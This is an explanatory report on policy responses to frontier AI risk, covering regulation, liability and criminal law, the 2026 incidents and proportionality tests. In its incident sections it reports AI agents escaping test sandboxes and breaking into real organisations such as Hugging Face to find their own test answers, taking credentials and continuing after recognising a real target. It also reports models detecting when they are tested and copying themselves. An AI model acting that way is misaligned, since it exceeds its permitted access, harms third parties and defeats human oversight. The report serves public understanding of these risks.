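# Government responses to advanced AI risk: regulation, public investment and criminal law compared

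## What can governments do about the risks of advanced AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software, interpret images and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build frontier models. Many of their products now work as AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human intervention.

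Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because AI capabilities keep advancing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability alone, with no fixed figure for model size or training computation, and includes the agents that companies build on top of the models. That definition suits a scientific survey, but a company needs to know in advance whether a legal duty applies to it. Some laws therefore use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which the duties begin.

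### Three routes to serious harm

The simplest route to harm is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a model to gain skill or speed they lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. It also states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

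An AI accident is harm that nobody intends, such as when a system fabricates information, writes faulty code or takes a damaging step while doing an ordinary task. Agents increase the risk because they act on their own, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models. These count as accidents if people could still stop the systems involved.

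The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen only if a system had the capabilities to undermine human control, it tended to use them that way, and people had deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm.

Official definitions of loss of control differ somewhat. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A temporary failure to shut down one model could count under that wording, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for situations with no practical way to regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*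 (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, although both the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53 cover loss of control. The wording matters when a developer has to decide whether an event is reportable.

The three routes also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could cause loss of control on purpose by releasing a highly autonomous system. Experts disagree about how likely any such scenario is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025 and so could not cover the incidents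 of 2026.

The responses available to a government depend partly on how AI causes harm. If someone misuses it, prosecutors can pursue the culprit. If there is an accident, victims can usually sue a company that has assets. After a severe loss of control, there might be nobody able to prosecute or sue, so only what the government did beforehand would help, including any harmful conduct it deterred by threatening penalties.

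### Four ways to change behaviour

**Rules** set duties in advance. A statute or regulator may require a developer to test a model, report incidents or keep a working means of shutting the system down. If the developer fails to comply, the regulator can order a correction, withhold permission or seek a fine. However, in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an economic model of accidents, regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little about the activity. This problem is severe for frontier AI because developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

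**Public investment** pays for knowledge and defences that the market supplies too little of. A method for detecting a dangerous capability would help every developer and the public, but a company that paid for it would get only a fraction of the benefit, so companies have too little reason to fund such work. Governments can fund it or run their own testing bodies, as the United Kingdom does with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can also harden power grids and hospitals against attack, which helps even when nobody knows which model the attacker used. However, public investment places no duty on developers, who may ignore the research findings.

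**Civil liability** makes the party responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. It falls mostly under tort law, which covers wrongs for which a victim can sue. The amount owed depends on the size of the loss and very little on how badly the defendant behaved. Simons's *The Crime/Tort Distinction* compares three road accidents with identical injuries. In the first, the car had a manufacturing flaw that no amount of care by the carmaker could have prevented; in the second, a driver glanced away for a moment; in the third, a driver overtook dangerously on a busy highway. The carmaker and both drivers owe the same damages. Courts can add punitive damages in bad cases, but rarely do.

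Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm before it happens, and leaves them free to choose the cheapest way of doing so. That incentive weakens if the harm exceeds what the company could pay, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability and regulation on both points, and also on whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run. By this analysis, liability is well suited to common, modest harms when it is clear who caused them, but poorly suited to harms that kill many people or bankrupt whoever is responsible.

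**Criminal law** punishes and condemns. Its purpose differs from that of damages, even when the defendant loses the same amount of money. Damages succeed if they make the victim whole, even if the defendant ends up no worse off than before the wrong. Punishment that leaves the offender no worse off has failed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains. A guilty verdict is itself a public censure, even before any sentence. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used this condemnation to distinguish punishment from mere penalties such as parking tickets, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes the distinction as widely accepted.

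Simons borrows from the legal scholar Robert Cooter the related idea that tort law sometimes puts a price on an activity, while criminal law only forbids. Society may want people to keep driving or releasing software as long as they pay for the losses they cause, but it doesn't want any burglary. A legislature that criminalizes some kind of AI development is therefore claiming that no one should do it, however much they would be willing to pay.

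A regulator's fine, which lawyers call a civil penalty, falls between damages and criminal punishment. It goes to the state, like a criminal fine, but carries no conviction. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, compared civil and criminal penalties in *Civil Money Penalties as a Sanction* (1972). A criminal penalty brings disgrace and legal disabilities and requires special procedural protections, and an agency cannot impose one alone. Federal agencies already used civil penalties routinely, collecting them in more than 15,000 cases in fiscal year 1971. ACUS especially favoured them for conduct that people would not readily see as deserving prison. But it also noted that agencies settled well over 90 percent of cases and sometimes gave up regulatory aims for whatever sum they could collect.

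### Timing, proof, people and reversal

| Response | When it acts | Who must prove what | Who bears the burden | What the state can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Before harm | The company proves safety if it needs approval; otherwise the regulator proves a breach | Usually the company | The rule, though not the costs or delay it has already caused |
| Public investment | Before harm | Nobody, in a legal sense; officials justify a budget | Taxpayers | Future spending |
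| Civil liability | After harm, with some deterrence beforehand | The victim, on the balance of probabilities | Usually the company | A judgment, on appeal; courts can also revise the doctrine |
| Criminal law | After an offence, which need not have caused harm | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | Companies and individuals; only individuals go to prison | A conviction, though not time already served |

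Criminal law punishes people after an offence, but the offence can be dangerous conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, such as drunk driving. Tort law usually offers a remedy only after an injury, with exceptions such as court orders to stop a nuisance. A person who merely fears a developer's next model will therefore seldom have a tort claim, although regulation and criminal law can both apply to that developer before anyone is hurt.

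Criminal cases require stronger proof than civil ones. In England, a civil claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, while a prosecutor must make the jury sure of guilt. ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof* describes these unofficially as the "51% test" and the "99% test". In the US, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law*, the usual civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which any probability above 50 percent meets. Between that and the criminal standard is "clear and convincing evidence", which means highly probable. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a developer's carelessness caused an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital should win its lawsuit, but a criminal prosecution on the same evidence should fail.

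Whether the regulator or the developer bears the burden of proof can matter more than the standard to be met. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can sell it while little is known about it, but if the developer must prove that it is safe, the developer cannot sell it until then. Because the evidence on the gravest risks of frontier AI is thin, this choice can determine whether a model is sold.

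Tort and criminal law also differ in the state of mind they require. Ordinary carelessness is usually enough for a tort, and some areas of tort law require no fault at all. Crimes tend to require a more culpable mental state (mens rea), such as gross negligence or recklessness, although Simons calls this a crude generalisation with many exceptions. This difference affects who is held liable. Employers are liable in tort for wrongs their employees commit at work, so victims normally sue the company. To imprison someone, prosecutors must show that a particular person had the required state of mind, which may be difficult in a company where hundreds of people contribute to one model.

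Governments can reverse some of these measures more easily than others. A convicted person may lose the right to vote, practise a profession or enter other countries, and these effects outlast the sentence. According to Simons, criminal law also adapts more slowly than tort law, because legislatures write it in statutes, while judges can extend tort law to new kinds of wrongdoing case by case. But failing to act can also have irreversible effects. Although a mistaken temporary ban wastes time and money, once a developer has published an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it, even if releasing it was a mistake.

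### How the four combine: the example of drug safety

States rarely choose one of these responses and leave the rest. US drug law uses all four.

Federal law forbids anyone to sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application, under US Code's *21 USC § 355* (2011). The company must test the drug and send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the known risks, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The company needs permission even to begin trials on people, and oversight continues while the drug is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Congress built this system in stages, starting in 1906.

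Public money supports the underlying science, largely through the National Institutes of Health, which funds basic research that no single drug company would pay for. Patients injured by a drug can sue the manufacturer, which gives the company a reason to be more careful than the FDA requires. Criminal law backs the approval requirement by making it a federal offence to sell an unapproved drug, with a longer maximum sentence for a seller who meant to defraud or mislead.

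An approval scheme for AI would have to rely on weaker tests than drug approval does. A drug has a fixed composition, which the application must state in full, and trials can test it for a defined use. A frontier model has an open-ended range of uses, and its developer may not know all of its capabilities at release.

### Other tools

Governments also use instruments outside these four groups. Some are voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with him that relies on internal and external auditors. Export controls are binding, but they govern who may obtain advanced chips, not how domestic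 developers behave. An interim US rule of 16 November, described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), targets Chinese developers' practice of renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Limits on data centres restrict computing power at home, though their supporters often care more about electricity bills than about AI safety. US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

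### The position in December 2026

Binding laws in force include the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, and laws in several US states, such as California's Senate Bill 53. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump will remain president and has opposed measures that could hold the industry back. Members of Congress have proposed federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that they had not agreed on which of these to enact or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

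Public spending on advanced AI risk is recent and has grown since 2023, when the UK government set up the body that became AISI. Governments have found it easier to build institutions than technical capacity. Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, with data up to August 2026, most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

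Two pending US bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would prohibit the development of AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and individuals who violated its prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

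## What harm has advanced AI done, and what could it do?

There are three kinds of evidence about the dangers of frontier AI. Recorded harm is damage that people or organisations have already suffered. Measured capability is what a model, or a person using one, managed to do in a test. A forecast is a judgement about the future. People debating AI policy often confuse the three, for instance by treating a test score as proof that an attack is coming.

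### AI agents that entered real systems

In the best-documented case, which began on 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack ended on 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

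The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data compromised was test solutions in five datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also got into accounts on four other online services, which OpenAI (2026) did not name.

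The agents were looking for the answers to their own test, and most of their 17,600 actions failed. Security researchers were more worried about how little OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in its August technical report that it had missed several earlier warnings.

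The case also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, its code ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and it took that company's credentials. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three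 organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026).

The Australian case involved OpenAI agents that were apparently doing research tasks, not hacking tests. Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, documented the agents' attempts to take data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then confirmed that one agent had opened public and non-public files in a statistics database for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and had written files to an internal server. The activity goes back to at least March, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September. AI Central also reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images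 on public websites. OpenAI can't warn the people affected because it can't match the images to accounts.

In September, Spain's data protection authority reported the first data breach notified to it that was blamed on an autonomous AI agent. The agent reportedly altered personal records and obtained invoice data from a company. The authority's deputy director warned that this account came from the affected company and that one notification could not establish a trend (Help Net Security, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, 2026).

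None of these cases met the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people could still stop the systems. Some might count under the EU code's broader wording. There may be more cases than those known, because most were found in developers' reviews of their own tests and some victims did not know that anyone had broken in. Whether anyone committed a crime depends partly on what people at the companies knew.

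### Criminals with AI tools

Deliberate misuse has affected far more people. On 13 November the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, a free hacking tool that directs AI models made by other companies. Criminals and spies have used it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

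The largest ARTEX campaign went through a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, and accounts of its scale differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations, whereas iAfrica describes 2,250 attempts and at least 162 confirmed compromises. The figure of 162 is safer to use.

In May, Google caught hackers who had used an AI model to find an unknown software flaw, and it told Fortune (2026) that it had disrupted the operation before any damage was done. In June, Google sued a China-based group that it accuses of using Gemini to run scams at scale. OECD's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026) puts the losses in the millions of dollars across hundreds of thousands of victims, but the figures come from an AI-generated summary of one side's claims.

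It is unclear how much of this damage AI added, because criminals stole bank data and ran scams long before they had language models, and nobody has measured how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. The FBI's evidence is strongest on the attacks' speed and the skill they required. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and people with little expertise could run them. Most of the attackers' ARTEX installations that the FBI analysed used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, so legal duties on American developers alone would have missed much of this activity.

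### The PHP flaws and the November outages

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Its maintainers had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that on 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's tools, showed that attackers could exploit it. The maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after two months of confidential work with companies and governments. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to patch, and MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 for both flaws.

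Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the flaw within about a day. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) relays conflicting accounts of whether the attacks succeeded. Amazon's security team described the flaw as "broadly exploited in the wild", while the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by 24 October. The clearest recorded damage is therefore disruption and the cost of emergency repairs.

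People disagree about whether the episode shows that AI helps or harms security. Defenders used AI to find the flaws and had a fix ready before most attackers knew of them. But Tom's Hardware points out that one could argue the flaws were harmless until AI made them exploitable.

The larger worry is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). From 12 November, a series of failures hit Microsoft's email services, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). Security experts and US officials told CNA that rushed patching was probably a major factor. The evidence is thin so far. Microsoft and JPMorgan gave other explanations, and only the NSA outage had been publicly linked to a flaw found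 by AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

### How far the damage is from catastrophe

Several US laws and bills treat an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures about 50 people, or causes about $1 billion in damage. No deaths or serious injuries are known to have resulted from the 2026 cyber incidents.

Nobody has published a total for the money lost, but the average cost of a data breach gives a rough upper limit. IBM puts that average at $4.99 million, according to AI Central. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases above involve about a dozen organisations or online services. Twelve average breaches would cost about $60 million, or 6 percent of the threshold. The real figure is probably much lower, because the agents took little and did very little damage.

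The margin is smaller for criminal attacks. Applying the same average to the 162 organisations in the ConnectWise case gives about $800 million. That is almost certainly far too high, because ConnectWise mainly serves the IT providers of small businesses, and small businesses tend to lose less. But modest losses can add up very quickly when an attack on one widely used supplier reaches many of its customers.

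The nationwide halt to US flights on 13 November, when airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, is the only event here estimated to have cost billions of dollars. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave that estimate, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026), but officials have not attributed the failure to AI or to a cyberattack. If investigators trace it to a rushed repair of a flaw that AI found, AI will have contributed to the loss without anyone misusing it.

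### What tests of cyber capability show

The UK's AISI builds simulated computer networks and counts how many steps of an attack a model completes without human help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes one such test, in which taking over a simulated company network requires 32 steps. With equal computing budgets, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a larger budget on the same network, and the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

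These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because no staff defended them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But models got further when AISI gave them more computing power, so a score achieved with a fixed amount of it may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

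The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that these abilities carry over to real systems. OpenAI drew the same conclusion, citing AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, complex operations. The target was a working company whose security team detected and stopped the agents, but only after they had got in. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in its public products, so the attack is better evidence of what the models can do than of what an ordinary customer could get from them.

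### The biology trial

Biological risk depends on whether a model can help an untrained person do difficult laboratory work. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together imitate building a virus from genetic material.

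Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The groups differed by only one success, and the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

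AI made a much bigger difference on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how well novices with AI models and novices with only the internet answered biology questions relevant to weapons risk. The AI group was about four times as accurate, and on several question sets it beat experts. The gap between the two studies' results suggests that handling cells and equipment takes practice that a chatbot does not easily replace.

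The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is already dated, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 enabled novices to do a virologist's work, but much weaker evidence about newer models or about people who already have some training.

### Testing for loss of control

Tests for loss of control check whether a model has abilities that could contribute to it, such as copying itself to another computer or noticing when it is being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models' success rate on simplified self-copying tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, but considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use. This makes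 other safety tests less reliable, since a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

Of the models in Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then dismissed the idea. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated cases prove little. OpenAI's experience in July suggests the opposite, because one of the models that escaped was more capable than anything the company had released.

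### What experts expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was about 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

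Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-term predictions, are less worried about AI than AI experts are. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. However, neither group has given much reason to trust its forecasts of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent.

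Forecasts on biology are more specific. FRI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to about 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but FRI found that a model had already done so by April 2025. The 1.5 percent estimate may still be wrong, because the laboratory trial suggests that a high score on a written test may be a poor guide to how much AI helps a novice in practice. The experts gave their estimates before the trial's results were available.

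The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single probability of harm. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up sharply, and it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. It also stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, but this was out of date within six months.

### A normal technology or an abnormal one?

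Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known sceptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from how quickly organisations adopt it. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and they expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and correct failures. They also argue that a model's developer often cannot judge whether a request is harmful, because the same email might be marketing or fraud. They therefore favour defences where an attack would arrive, such as spam filters and well-maintained software. They regard experts' probabilities of extinction as guesses, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on.

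Some evidence from 2026 fits this account. CNA reported that only 1,363 of the 100,000 software flaws disclosed during the year, about 1.4 percent, were known to have been exploited. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, put the historical rate at 5 or 6 percent and said he saw no sign of an increase. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and attackers may yet exploit more of this year's flaws. Daniel also expects new software to become safer as developers check it with AI before release.

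But Daniel also observes that attackers used to need months to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack and now need hours or days, which supports the alarmed side. In a post after the November outages, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth argued that AI lets attackers exploit flaws "far faster than software makers have time to fix them". NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* calls her post alarmist, and she accepted that faulty updates probably explained most of the outages. Still, if the sceptics' case depends on society having time to adapt, the speed of attacks matters more than the share of flaws exploited.

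The writer Scott Alexander disputed the assumption of slow adoption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that individuals take up AI at work without waiting for their institutions, even in medicine and law. A deeper disagreement is about whether AI could come to do AI research itself and improve too quickly for anybody to adapt. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which this happens within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), its forecasters agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed about whether the most extreme capabilities are near.

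The incidents of 2026 don't settle that dispute. Sceptics can point out that the test environments failed in ordinary ways that better security would have prevented. Those who are alarmed can reply that two of the best-resourced developers in the world failed at ordinary security, with systems much weaker than those they hope to build. Governments therefore face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in poor rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

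| Risk | Recorded harm | Measured capability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | **Strong** evidence of theft, fraud and disruption; no known deaths, and no confirmed AI-caused loss near $1 billion | **Strong**: steep gains in AISI's simulated networks, though these lacked active defenders | **Moderate**: wide agreement that attacks will get faster, but not on whether defenders will keep up |
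| Biological harm | **None** publicly confirmed | **Mixed**: large gains on written problems; no significant gain in a small laboratory trial of mid-2025 models | **Weak**: expert median of 0.3 percent a year for a major human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5 percent with highly capable AI |
| Loss of control | **None** in the strict sense; several failures of containment, with limited damage | **Limited**: progress on simplified tasks; signs that models can recognise tests | **Weak**: medians for extinction-level outcomes run from 0.38 percent to about 5 percent, on differently worded questions |

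## How do we test whether a government response is proportionate?

A government response is proportionate if the harm it is likely to prevent justifies its burdens, and if those burdens are no greater than necessary. To test this, courts in Europe and many other places ask a series of questions about any measure that limits someone's rights, while economists compare a measure's costs and benefits in money. Both methods need some estimate of the harm, and the evidence behind such estimates is weak for the most serious risks of frontier AI.

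### The legal test

The test that British courts use goes back to *R v Oakes*, a Canadian case of 1986, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). It has four steps, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025):

1. Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
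2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim?
4. Fair balance: does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the people it affects and the interests of the community?

*Shvidler* concerned a businessman whose assets the UK government froze after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Supreme Court majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, but must give weight to the government's view where ministers have more expertise or democratic responsibility. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought judges would abdicate their responsibility if they deferred to the government's own opinion that it had struck a fair balance, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*.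 The majority also held that an aim of vital national importance can justify measures that advance it less directly. That would help a government defending a rule against AI catastrophe, because it could rarely prove that the rule had prevented a disaster.

In an earlier British case, *Bank Mellat*, the court found sanctions on an Iranian bank disproportionate because the government could not explain why it had treated that bank differently from others. The sanctions were meant to keep money from Iran's nuclear weapons programme, but the government relied on ordinary precautions for other Iranian banks that posed the same risk. An AI rule that singled out one developer without a good reason would have the same weakness.

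EU courts generally apply the test more strictly to national laws than to the EU's own. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually strike down an EU law only if it is manifestly disproportionate, but they normally require a member state to have chosen the least restrictive means. The same audit rule could therefore survive as an EU regulation but fail as a national law. *Principle of Proportionality*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, notes a long-standing criticism that the EU's highest court neglects the fair-balance step and so protects individual rights too little.

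### A yearly safety audit, step by step

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to pay an independent evaluator to audit it once a year. The evaluator tests the developer's models, inspects its security and reports to a regulator.

The aim is to prevent mass casualties and very large economic losses, and no court is likely to find that unimportant.

Suitability is harder to show, but a court requires only a rational connection between the measure and its aim, not proof that the measure will work. The incidents of 2026 show such a connection. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not learn that its models had entered real systems until it reviewed its old test runs. An outside auditor reading the same records might have raised the alarm sooner. But a developer can train and deploy a new model between yearly audits, and the tests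 are imperfect.

The necessity step compares the measure with milder ones. Voluntary audits, such as those in the September accord between President Trump and six technology companies, are less intrusive, but a developer can abandon them. Mandatory incident reports are cheaper, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. The strongest alternative is probably a narrower audit, such as one covering only the most capable models. If this gave nearly all the protection at much lower cost, the government would have to explain why it wanted a broader audit.

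Whether a response strikes a fair balance depends mainly on who has to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of leading developers, accepts that small startups unable to afford even a basic audit might never launch their products. It also warns that any threshold for deciding whom to audit will be imprecise, citing training computation as a measure that worked for a while and then stopped working. A yearly audit of the largest developers would probably strike a fair balance, but requiring one from every company that adapts an existing model might not.

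The closest precedent is the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, including a risk assessment and an independent audit at the platform's expense. Amazon argued that online shops do not cause the risks these duties address, that milder measures would work and that the costs were too high. The court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but upheld them. It held that consumer protection can justify even substantial economic losses for some companies, and that a milder option does not by itself make an EU law unlawful.

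The ruling is also relevant to compute thresholds. Amazon wanted the EU to judge platforms by their social and economic effects instead of counting users. The court accepted the user count because case-by-case judgements would have been slower and more expensive. A legislature could defend a compute threshold on the same grounds, at least while training computation remains a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities.

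The judgment is not final, because the Commission has appealed despite winning the case. It argues that the court should not have let Amazon challenge these provisions in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The analogy is also imperfect, because Amazon conceded that people could sell illegal products on online marketplaces, whereas a frontier developer could dispute whether AI catastrophe is a realistic prospect.

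### Cost-benefit analysis and the break-even point

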